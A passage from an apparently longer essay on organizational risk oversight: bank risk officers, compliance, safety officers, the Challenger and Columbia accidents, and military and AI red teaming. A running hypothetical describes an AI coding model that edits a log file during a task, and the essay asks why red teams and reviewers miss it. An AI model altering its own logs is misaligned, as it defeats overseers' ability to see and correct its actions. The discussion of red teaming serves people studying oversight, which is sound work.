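The studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they define a chief risk officer differently. Ellul and Yerramilli counted any officer with bank-wide responsibility for risk, even one titled chief credit officer, and found that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only officers with the word "risk" in their title, and found that 4 of the 23 largest banks still had none in 2010.

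Risk officers with the same title do different jobs. The study *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some who wanted to be expert advisers on major decisions and others who wanted to build risk into how their bank measured performance. An officer who sees the job as helping traders use the bank's full risk allowance may well encourage credit derivatives. A well-paid officer at another bank, backed by an experienced board committee, may be able to tell the traders to stop.

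The outcomes also differ. A bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if some of the derivatives offset other risks or if it has become more careful with its loans.

The four studies' results are roughly what we would expect if an independent and powerful risk function reduces losses somewhat, some risk officers encouraged the instruments they believed in, and banks forced to appoint a risk officer often choose someone who changes little. The same assumptions would fit JPMorgan's $6 billion loss on a trading strategy in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that the bank had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer at the time. How a board uses its risk function may matter more than whether it has one. *Risk governance*, another study of US banks, found that boards' practices for deciding how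 much risk to accept were strongly associated with both the banks' performance and their tail risk.

The bank studies measure securities, share prices and bad loans, so they don't establish that anyone outside the risk department looked less carefully. Licensing is one possible explanation for one of the results. The idea is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it in banks.

### Separate compliance departments

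Lawyers have had a similar argument about compliance, the work of making sure a company follows the law and its own rules. In many companies, the legal department used to do this work. Under pressure to take compliance more seriously, companies began to create separate compliance departments, whose chief does not report to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer.

DeStefano (2014) concluded in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* that a separate compliance department may not make wrongdoing more visible, make companies obey the law more often, or strengthen their commitment to ethics. She reviewed the literature and interviewed 70 general counsels and chief compliance officers, according to the article's summary from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. She would rather the government reward companies for studying how their employees actually work, including the informal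 networks missing from organization charts.

DeStefano rightly calls her conclusion a hypothesis. Seventy interviews can show how a separate department might backfire, but not that companies with one break the law more often. The people she interviewed also had a stake in the answer, since a general counsel loses authority when compliance moves out of the legal department.

Her comparison is also limited to specialist departments, since a company that keeps compliance in the legal department still gives it to specialists. It therefore provides little evidence about leaving compliance to the sales staff.

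The best reply is that a separate compliance department is more independent. A general counsel's job is to defend the company, and a lawyer preparing that defense may not want an investigator to write down everything that went wrong. If the same lawyer also sets the compliance officer's pay, the officer is in much the same position as the oil company's safety managers, whose site bosses judged their performance. Martinez (2020) explains in *Complex Compliance Investigations* that the compliance field has borrowed heavily from research on corporate governance, which holds that the way a firm divides work and control affects the quality of its decisions. On this view, structure matters a great deal. It isn't sufficient, though, and a company could keep a separate department while also following DeStefano's proposal to look at how people really work.

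*The Criminalization of Compliance*, a law review article, recounts that Intel's compliance program was once held up as a national model. New York's attorney general later alleged in a complaint that the program's actual effect was to school executives "in cover-up, rather than compliance". Executives had urged one another to be careful about what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them.

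If the attorney general was right, Intel's program taught people exactly what a violation looked like, and they used that knowledge to leave less evidence. Licensing would stop people from seeing a problem, whereas Intel's executives allegedly saw it and kept others from learning about it. Training can make people better at noticing problems but also make concealment worse.

### A simple model of who notices

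A little arithmetic shows how much licensing could matter. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a company has *n* units, and each has a chance *q* of noticing a given risk. A central safety team has a chance *c* of noticing it. The risk goes unnoticed only if everybody misses it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one party notices is:

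1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Take ten units, each with a 10% chance, and no central team. The chance that all ten miss the risk is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the company notices it 65% of the time. Now add a central team that catches half of the risks in its remit and none outside it. What happens next depends on how the units react:

| Situation | Each unit's chance (*q*) | Risk inside the remit | Risk outside the remit |
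|---|---|---|---|
| No central team | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| Central team, units as watchful as before | 10% | 83% | 65% |
| Central team, units slightly less watchful | 8% | 78% | 57% |
| Central team, units much less watchful | 4% | 67% | 34% |

If the units stay watchful, the company gains from having the team and loses nothing. If each unit's chance of noticing a risk, *q*, drops to 4%, the company is barely better at noticing the risks the team was hired to find and about half as good at noticing everything else. Within its remit, the team helps only if *q* stays above about 3.5%. The edited log file belongs in the right-hand column.

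Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the company's risks fall inside the remit. With units at 8%, the company notices more risks in total if at least 39% of them are inside. With units at 4%, at least 95% must be inside, and no list of categories is likely to cover that many. A company may still accept the trade if the risks inside the remit are far worse than the others, but in the last row it gains only two percentage points on those risks.

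The last row may also bear on the Dodd–Frank results. A team can be good at its job while the company as a whole barely improves, because the units become less attentive, which cancels out the team's work. A before-and-after comparison of the company would then find roughly no effect. Such a finding can't rule out licensing, but it doesn't show that licensing happened at the banks, since a powerless committee would produce the same result.

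The model's weakest assumption is that the units miss risks independently. People in the same company often share training, software and bonus criteria, so different units may overlook the same risks. If all ten units noticed or missed exactly the same risks, they would be no better than one unit, and the chance of noticing a risk without a central team would be 10% rather than 65%.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, half of the risks are ones that no unit can see from its own position, and each unit has a 20% chance of noticing any of the others. The average chance per unit is still 10%, but the company now notices only 45% of its risks. Subprime mortgages before the financial crisis were partly like this. Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on senior managers who knew about the mortgages on their own books but did not realize that they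 were also exposed through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. A trading desk could have managed its own share carefully without knowing the company's total exposure.

Correlated misses strengthen the case for a central team, provided that the team can see risks the units can't. If the team has a 50% chance of catching a risk of either kind, and the units relax as much as in the last row of the table, the company notices 64% of the risks inside the team's remit, up from 45%. In the earlier case, the same relaxation left almost no gain. Outside the remit, the company notices 28% of risks, lower than in any earlier case.

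But a central team gets this advantage only if what it misses is independent of what the units miss. If it learns about the coding model from the product team's summary, and the summary leaves out the log files, the central team will miss them for the same reason the product team did. A team that reads some of the raw transcripts itself has a better chance of seeing what everyone else overlooked.

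## Do safety officers hear bad news, and are they heard?

The arithmetic about licensing counts a risk as noticed as soon as one person notices it. In a real company, that person usually has to tell someone else, who may have to tell a third person before anyone acts.

Suppose a technician at a gas plant finds that a colleague has switched off a gas detector beside a compressor because it kept giving false alarms. The technician tells the site's safety officer, who tells the plant manager. Replacing the detector would mean stopping the compressor for two days, and the manager would rather wait for the planned spring shutdown. The news now has to reach an executive who can overrule the manager. It can stop at any of these steps, for a different reason at each.

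### From the technician to the safety officer

Safety officers may miss bad news because they are busy with other work. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest survey of what safety professionals do, which had 5,495 participants in 12 countries. The survey identified 22 tasks that more than 60% of respondents in every country performed, including checking compliance, writing policies and procedures, investigating accidents, and doing inspections and audits. Much of this is paperwork, though inspections do take officers to where people work.

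Checking compliance can also make people less willing to talk. Many companies, with or without a central safety team, try to keep work safe by planning centrally how people should do it and then looking for departures from the plan. No plan covers everything, so people adapt. *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, relays the argument that workers may adapt covertly when a company makes no room for adaptation. Switching off a detector that gives false alarms is an adaptation, though a bad one, and a technician who mentions it to the safety officer is reporting a colleague for breaking a rule.

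What an officer hears also depends on why managers want one. In a 1995 paper described in the same review, Andrew Hale distinguished three roles. An expert knows more about a hazard than the manager. A coordinator takes on safety tasks because the manager is short of time. A controller takes on checks that managers probably wouldn't carry out properly themselves. When the officer is a controller, the officer may start blaming people and the manager may become evasive. When the officer is a coordinator, the manager may pay little attention to safety and regard it as someone else's job, which amounts to organizational licensing. The review describes this as a danger but doesn't measure it.

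*The Value Proposition for the Occupational Health and Safety Professional* (Borys, 2014), another literature review, includes some more encouraging evidence. It cites a survey of 131 workers on a British construction site, whose two most trusted sources of information about risk were the site's safety manager and the national regulator. It also discusses a study of offshore oil and gas in which having a safety officer on the installation was associated with worse safety scores. The worse scores were linked to a greater tendency to report accidents, so Borys suggests that the officers may have got people to report more. If so, a good officer can worsen a site's safety scores without making the site more dangerous.

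### The ally and the police officer

Suppose the safety officer does hear about the detector. The officer then has to give the plant manager bad news, and will need that manager's cooperation on something else next month.

Most research on the safety officer's job comes back to this conflict. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found 25 factors that shape what safety professionals do. Some are institutional, such as the law and the company's financial goals. Others are relational, such as ties with line managers, or individual, such as the officer's own knowledge. In their account, safety professionals deal with other people by challenging them, using authority, influencing them and forming alliances. An officer who challenges a manager may well lose an ally. The review also found little empirical research on the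 job, so its list shows which factors might matter but not how much each one does.

The following year, the same researchers reported their own study, *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), based on interviews with 13 senior safety professionals at one large company, which a US health agency's summary identifies as an energy company. Rae and Provan describe the method in *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, an episode of their podcast. Provan, a safety professional himself, asked each person four open questions, such as how organizations best manage safety and what the person's main successes had been. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Rae and Provan then read the transcripts separately, and before they compared notes, what they had picked out as important overlapped by roughly 50% to 70%.

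The interviewees all thought that good relationships mattered more than formal authority, but they wanted the authority too, in case the relationships failed. They believed that line managers should make safety decisions, but they also felt a moral duty to "draw the line" when a manager was about to do something unsafe, which amounts to taking the decision away from the manager.

All 13 worked for the same employer, so the study can't show whether these beliefs are common in the profession or specific to the company. Some support from elsewhere comes from safety coordinators on Danish building projects, whose work the Safety and Health Innovation Network also covers. They described being torn between "the policeman" and "the pleaser".

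Provan first thought safety professionals couldn't both help managers and stand up to them, but he now thinks they have to. Rae compares them to a tax accountant, who helps a client pay as little as possible but refuses to help break the law. That seems to describe a good safety officer, but Rae also points out that the accountant has an easier job. An accountant can cite a statute and an engineer can cite a calculation, but most safety decisions are also decisions about production or money, and often no rule settles them. If the law requires a working gas detector beside the compressor, the officer can insist on it, but if the law only requires "adequate" gas detection, the officer has to argue about what is adequate with a manager who controls the schedule.

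How safety officers argue also affects whether managers listen. Australian research in the Safety and Health Innovation Network's review found that safety professionals most often start with a reasoned case, which managers consider the most effective approach. If that fails, they commonly cite a policy or regulation. Safety professionals use this tactic widely, even though both they and managers rate it as one of the less effective, and safety professionals believe it damages relationships over time. Managers with a command-and-control style seem to provoke more hard tactics like this one, so a manager who is already unreceptive may also hear a less persuasive version of the news.

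Safety officers can change bad news when they try to persuade managers to act on it. At a large French construction company, safety professionals switched between financial, managerial, legal and moral arguments to suit the listener, and they used their control over incident reports to gain influence. This is understandable for people with little formal power, but it means that the safety officer also filters what managers hear. If a plant manager responds mainly to costs, the officer will describe a detector problem as a threat to the insurance premium, and may not mention a worry that nobody can put a price on.

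### Getting past the plant manager

If the plant manager still says no, the officer needs a way to raise the concern with someone else, and it helps if the officer doesn't work for that manager. The Safety and Health Innovation Network warns that officers who report to a project's manager can become "captured", meaning they end up protecting the manager, often by producing the paperwork that shows compliance. Officers who report elsewhere are harder for the manager to ignore, but they may be absent when decisions are made.

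An American study published in 2002 found that construction projects had more accidents on average when the safety officer reported to the site manager than when the officer reported to a senior safety manager or to head office. This comparison matters most for deciding who should be the officer's boss, but it has the same selection problem as the bank studies. The review cites no other such comparison for construction and reports very little evidence for one structure over another.

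Many officers have no regular access to executives. In a French survey in the same review, 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. Research in Québec found that managers often asked safety staff about specific technical matters but rarely about strategic ones, such as which machine to buy. Access may be better in Britain, where 55% of the 3,939 safety professionals in a survey cited by Borys reported directly to the board.

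For *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, Balu interviewed 30 safety specialists and technical experts at nine companies in Australia's resources sector to examine Andrew Hopkins's argument that decentralization at BP had contributed to "blindness to major risk". The interviewees worked on hazards such as fires and explosions, so they were closer to the work of detecting danger than most of the people in the studies above.

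Balu found that they typically couldn't fulfill their responsibilities within their defined roles and had to challenge the limits of their position or get around them. In the French construction study, for example, safety professionals cultivated colleagues in important posts, who could get them into discussions of purchasing or design. They also built networks outside the company, including with regulators and even competitors, whose support made their ideas harder to dismiss.

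Balu concluded that structure does affect whether safety-critical technical details travel reliably, as Hopkins had argued, but that three other factors can strengthen or weaken an expert's influence:

- support from leaders, above all the chief executive, who can also change the structure
- management systems
- the expert's personal credibility

These factors help explain why two officers with the same reporting line can have very different careers. They also make it harder to credit the reporting line with a result, since a chief executive who cares about safety may both improve the structure and listen more. The study measured how much influence the professionals thought they had, and people who feel ignored may be wrong about why. It does not show that companies with more influential experts had fewer fires.

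Balu's interviewees widely expected safety experts to be personally persuasive. Balu takes this as a sign that people had accepted that the experts would have little authority. Such a company may do well as long as it has a respected safety expert who knows whom to call. When that person retires, the organization chart stays the same, but the news about the detector may no longer reach anyone above the plant manager.

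### Do safety officers reduce accidents?

Borys's review is the most direct attempt to answer this question. An international network of safety practitioners' organizations commissioned it to find support for the profession's value. That is a reason for some caution, although Borys is frank about how weak much of the evidence is. Only two of the 58 articles reviewed provided what Borys calls strong evidence, and both were about construction.

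In the first, Cameron, Hare and Duff sent a questionnaire to 101 British construction companies that together employed 660 safety professionals. Companies with their own safety professional had an accident rate 60% lower than those that used only outside consultants. The rate was also 60% lower in companies that gave the safety professional management authority than in those where the professional could only advise. In every company where safety staff had full authority, they held a senior management position.

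In the second study, Rebbitt compared the number of safety professionals with death rates in construction in the United States, Britain and Canada. Having more safety professionals was correlated with fewer deaths. Rebbitt found no such correlation for "practitioners", who tend to have industry experience but less formal training.

These differences are large, and the safety staff probably account for some of them. But neither study assigned safety officers to some companies and not to others. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for other influences, such as a company's safety culture. Borys rates the two studies as strong because they examine the relationship directly, but says the research as a whole falls well short of the usual standards for a systematic review.

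Other studies in the review had different results. A study of 62 American hospitals found that safety professionals had no effect on injury rates. A British survey of 40 organizations found that those with more competent safety advice had worse safety performance, perhaps because dangerous industries hire better advisers. A more favorable Dutch evaluation of 17 projects at 29 companies found that safety projects were five times as likely to fail when neither a safety professional nor a top manager was driving them. This is evidence that safety projects need someone to drive them, though that person doesn't have to be a safety specialist.

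Provan and colleagues wrote in 2020, citing Borys, that there was no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals improve safety outcomes. Their reading seems fairer than the word "strong" suggests, at least outside construction. The evidence could mean that safety professionals improve outcomes, but it could also mean that careful companies hire more safety staff.

Injury rates are an even poorer measure of disaster risk. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and an excellent safety officer cuts this to 1 in 2,000. Over ten years, the chance of no explosion is about 99% without the officer and about 99.5% with the officer, so the plant's record would not show whether it had one. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group, such as 4,700 plants over a decade.

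Companies therefore tend to count what happens often, such as falls and cut hands. An officer can reduce those with better ladders and gloves without learning about the gas detector. Judging officers by the count can also reward the wrong one, since an officer who persuades people to report more will have worse figures for a while. A good record may only mean that the rare event hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch.

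### Challenger's absent safety staff

In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident realized after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when Morton Thiokol's engineers objected to the cold. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

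Before the Challenger launch, managers at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, heard the engineers' warning on a teleconference. They did not act on it or pass it on. The commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings. They also did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against the launch, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed sides. The usual account, that managers heard a warning and overruled it, is therefore true only of the managers on the teleconference.

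The commission thought it highly unlikely that the final decision-makers would have launched if they had known everything, though hindsight may have influenced that judgment. A safety officer on the teleconference with a direct line to those people could have told them in one phone call that the contractor's engineers still opposed launching. This is the best case for an independent safety function in the episode, because the officer wouldn't have needed to understand O-rings better than the engineers did.

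It is less clear what a safety officer could have done in the years before the launch. According to the commission, NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognize the problem with the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. NASA also minimized the problem in management briefings as it grew worse. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the commission concluded managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell senior shuttle officials or to act promptly.

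The commission concluded that particular managers held back what they knew, but Vaughan attributes the same silence to structural secrecy, which doesn't require anyone to withhold information deliberately. A manager who honestly believed that the joint was an acceptable risk would leave the doubts out of a short briefing to make room for something that seemed more urgent, and the readers at the top couldn't tell that anything was missing.

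The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers were concealing a danger, NASA needed different managers, or penalties for withholding bad news. If information was lost because of how the reviews worked, honest replacements would have produced much the same briefings. Adding a safety officer at the top of the chain wouldn't have helped much, because that officer would have read the same two pages as everyone else. The officer would have had to attend the engineers' all-day meeting or receive their charts directly. Vaughan's explanation fits the long history of the O-rings better, since it doesn't require dozens of people to have kept quiet about a danger they recognized. It fits the last night less well, because the managers on that call had just heard the objections and could easily have passed them on.

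### Columbia's silent safety staff

Seventeen years later, a second shuttle accident showed that disaster can happen even when safety staff attend the meetings. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The day after the space shuttle Columbia launched, engineers saw on film that foam had struck its wing, and they were worried. They made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit but got none. Safety staff attended the meetings where people discussed the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the safety staff went along with the analysis and did not question it independently.

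The board traced this partly to money and authority. NASA had created a safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the shuttle program's own safety staff still depended on the program for funding, and headquarters had little direct control over them. The board concluded that the program's safety staff were not independent.

Challenger's safety staff arguably lacked a place in the decision and Columbia's lacked independence, but in Columbia's case a failure to notice also overlapped with a failure to act. Nobody saw the hole in the wing because nobody with authority acted when engineers who suspected damage asked for a way to check. A safety officer couldn't have reported the hole either, but one with the power to order an inspection, rather than to stop a launch, could have insisted on getting pictures of the wing.

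The board's main structural remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every waiver from them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. At the oil company, by contrast, the site manager decided whether to grant waivers.

The board also wanted this authority to decide what counts as an anomaly. Foam had been falling off the tank since the early flights, and managers had come to treat it largely as a matter of repairs between missions. Routine maintenance doesn't need a waiver, so an authority that ruled only on waivers might never have heard about the foam.

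## What do red teams find, and what do they miss?

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's foam and went along with what they heard. An organization that wants to avoid this can assign some people to disagree. A red team is a group whose job is to attack or challenge a plan, system or model to find its weaknesses. In military exercises, the red side plays the enemy and the blue side owns the plan.

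A red team does little except look for problems, whereas a safety officer also has audits and paperwork. Suppose the AI company gives a red team two weeks with the coding model before its release. The team will find the edited log file only if logs are within its scope, it has access to the file, and someone on the team would recognize the edit as odd. The company will act only if the edit counts as a finding and someone is required to respond to it.

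### Why military red teams fail

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, lists five typical causes of failure:

- The team doesn't take its assignment seriously. Task force members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective.
- The bureaucracy "captures" the team, or the team tries to guess what its sponsor wants to hear.
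- The team is so far from the people making decisions that nobody uses its work.
- The team has too little contact with the people it is challenging, who dismiss it as one more critic on the sidelines.
- The team leaks its findings, and decision-makers stop trusting it.

A red team risks capture if it works closely with the people it tests and irrelevance if it keeps its distance. The Defense Science Board thinks success depends largely on managing this tradeoff.

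Its best example is a Navy program that began in the early 1970s to look for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The program had steady funding and access to the details of the submarine force. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine program's management who could order corrections.

For over ten years, a missile defense program had small groups of young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees try to build devices that would defeat American missile defenses, without any classified information about them. Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the task force couldn't tell whether the program had much effect on the defenses.

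These are the judgments of experienced insiders about cases they chose. The task force didn't count how many red teams failed or measure which cause was most common.

### Who sets the scope

Microsoft's AI red team starts with the real-world harm a product could do and works backward to how it might happen. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach based on more than 80 operations. It points out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarize patient records, and that mistakes would matter much more with patient records. A team therefore needs to know how a model will be used to tell which failures are important.

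Other red teams work from a list of terms they are given. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. One worked on a social media platform's system for commenting on users' posts. Each of the four members of his team had a set of keywords to monitor, and their discussions didn't go beyond the keywords. Another participant, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Both could do their jobs as assigned and still miss dangerous medical advice from a chatbot if it contained none of the listed terms.

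Reusing someone else's prompts also limits what testers check. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. Ten reused existing datasets and rarely challenged the definitions of harm built into them. One noticed that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. A model that passes thousands of such tests may have been given far fewer distinct ones.

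A company could set aside some time to look for risks that aren't already on its list. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies for commitments to find unknown kinds of risk, for instance through open-ended red teaming. Every company scored between 0% and 10%. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may explore more than they promise. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe investigating unfamiliar harms as a frequent part of their team's work at Microsoft, one of the 12 companies.

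The software reviewers who had specific assignments found more faults than those with general ones, so a defined scope isn't a mistake in itself. But problems outside that scope can go unnoticed if nobody looks for them.

### Who does the testing

All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming. Nineteen tested only single exchanges of one question and one answer. Such tests would not show the coding model editing its log, because it does so in the middle of a longer task.

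Company red teams may be broader than the group studied. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Microsoft's red team brings in specialists when it can't judge an answer itself, such as one about medicine, and works with psychologists and sociologists on how chatbots should respond to people in distress.

Testers' personal backgrounds matter too. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,000 AI-generated images that participants in an earlier challenge had submitted as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image. The researchers recruited 637 members of the public, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each image.

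The trained raters classed 24% of the images as unsafe. Compared with the public, they missed a large share of the images that showed bias and a smaller share of the sexual and violent ones. Two automated classifiers also did badly on bias. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the trained raters and both classifiers all rated 307 as safe.

Harm scores differed modestly between groups of the public. The probability that a woman would give an image a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that this gap stayed almost the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, so it didn't come only from those images.

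Modest differences between groups of raters can still change whether an image is flagged. When Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels, the panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that a panel from outside that group would probably have passed.

The study probably overstates how much an ordinary team misses, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. They also had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so the policy training itself may explain part of the gap. And the participants judged images they were given, whereas a red team has to find the problem first.

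### What testers may touch

A red team with only a chat window can't read log files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that finding no risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Results also depend on the team's instructions, the number of testing rounds and the tools the model can use.

Microsoft's red team often tests the whole product. In a video-processing application, it found an outdated software component that could have exposed internal systems. The component was separate from the AI model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw.

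Knowing a system well can also narrow what testers look for. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model look for flaws suggested by the training, and so end up testing what the developers have already defended against. Elsewhere, a manager told testers not to bother with published methods because the engineers would already have fixed those problems, but without those tests nobody would find out whether they had.

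One of the US missile defense agency's red teams consisted entirely of British citizens, who used foreign and unclassified American sources and had no direct contact with the people building the system. Such a team can show what an outsider could work out about the system, but it can't find flaws that only insiders can see.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes widening the scope of red teaming from the model to the whole system around it, including the organization and how people use the product. A red team with this scope could check whether the coding model edits its logs and also ask why nobody reads them. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should adopt the formal rules of engagement used in cybersecurity, which would make each side accountable to the other. Written rules would also leave a record of anything the company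 had put off-limits.

### What counts as a finding

In May 1942, Japanese naval officers spent four days gaming their planned operation at Midway. The Defense Science Board recounts that the admiral in charge overruled the umpires when their rulings hurt the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would react if American carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was so vague that there seemed to be no plan. Nobody made one, and American carriers did appear on the flank in the battle. The game had exposed the weakness, but the people running the game didn't treat that as a finding.

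Organizers can orchestrate an exercise even when it is advertised as an open test. The US military billed Millennium Challenge 2002 as an experiment in which the enemy side would have some freedom to act. A task force concluded that the organizers had orchestrated events and that the exercise was more of a demonstration than an experiment.

AI testers face a less dramatic version of this problem many times a day. For example, they must decide whether to record a failure when a model answers a dangerous request with instructions that wouldn't work. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked.

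Testers often use another model to judge the results of red teaming because there are too many for people to judge by hand. One tester helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions. The judging model applies whatever definition of harm its designers gave it, and that definition may not cover an edited log.

Many testers also measure their work by the share of attacks that succeed, but the engineer's case involved no attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user. Their team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and they think such an accident is probably worse than an attacker producing the same content on purpose.

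### Who has to respond

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. The testers therefore don't judge their own repairs, but the people responsible for the repairs also have a product to ship.

The timing of red teaming affects how willing people are to listen to its findings. Eleven of the participants Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

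Another red team paused the sensors connected to an AI weather prediction system. The organization's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. A more perceptive red team wouldn't have helped, because this one had found and reported the flaw.

A red team's rank also matters. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team had only four part-time interns. Many of the people interviewed had less than a year of experience, and the researchers found some of them through other participants, so their accounts show how companies can neutralize a red team but not how often this happens.

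Companies' written policies do little to require a response to red team findings. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies at 10% or lower for committing to use these findings in their risk models, which describe how a danger could lead to harm.

Losses compound across the steps. If, for illustration, 80% of serious problems make it through each of the five steps (scope, staffing, access, classification and response), the company acts on 0.8⁵ of them, or about 33%. Hiring perfect testers and changing nothing else would raise the figure only to 41%.

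### Dissent as an assignment

A red team disagrees because it was asked to, and this may weaken its effect on listeners. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by comparing sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered a case about compensation and read preprogrammed arguments presented as other people's. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high payment. Some participants were told that the dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked for the dissent, but the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and coded each as the participant's own or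 a paraphrase of what others had said.

In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. But participants hadn't known what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter had a better effect than all three devil's advocates.

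A good red team member most resembles the devil's advocate who really believed the assigned position. If that advocate is still less effective than an unassigned dissenter, hiring people who sincerely worry about AI won't entirely solve the problem, because colleagues know that objecting is their job. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking in a way that role-playing doesn't, and that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others from the majority view.

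The result applies only partly to technical red teams. A transcript that shows the model editing a log is evidence whether or not the tester is sincerely concerned, and a skeptic can check it. Sincerity matters more when people have to judge what the transcript means. If the product team calls the edit harmless, the engineer who found it by chance may be more persuasive than a professional objector. The red team could bring her to the meeting instead of presenting her case.

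President Kennedy did something similar during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Defense Science Board counts the episode as a successful use of a red team. Robert Kennedy and Ted Sorensen objected to the State Department's draft reply to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The president sent them to another room to write their own version, which he signed. He had deliberately chosen advisers, above all his brother, who would give him alternatives, so he had partly invited this dissent.

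### What red teams and outsiders catch

Red teams find serious problems that product teams have missed. Microsoft's red team found the outdated video component, which the product team then updated and isolated, and also found that one model's safeguards worked much less well for images than for text. War games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935 showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently, when most naval thinking still centered on battleships. But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which is a fair criticism of the publicity.

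These red teams found flaws that the product teams had missed and that would otherwise have remained until a customer or an attacker found them. Nobody knows what share of the flaws the red teams missed.

People outside the organization can find some of what red teams miss. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public, even without experience in adversarial testing, can reveal failures and unplanned uses that expert testers may not anticipate, such as failures in particular languages or cultures. Users already do some of this unprompted. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a tester who became interested in red teaming after seeing people on Reddit share conversations in which ChatGPT had given detailed answers about robbery.

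The Defense Science Board calls criticism of this sort "free red teaming". Its examples include an MIT professor's analysis of how well Patriot missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War. It considers a 1998 commission the most influential outside effort on missile defense. That commission looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. Donald Rumsfeld had chaired the commission and was Secretary of Defense when the task force reported, so the task force's praise should carry somewhat less weight. Still, Congress had created the commission by law, which made its findings harder to ignore than a professor's analysis.

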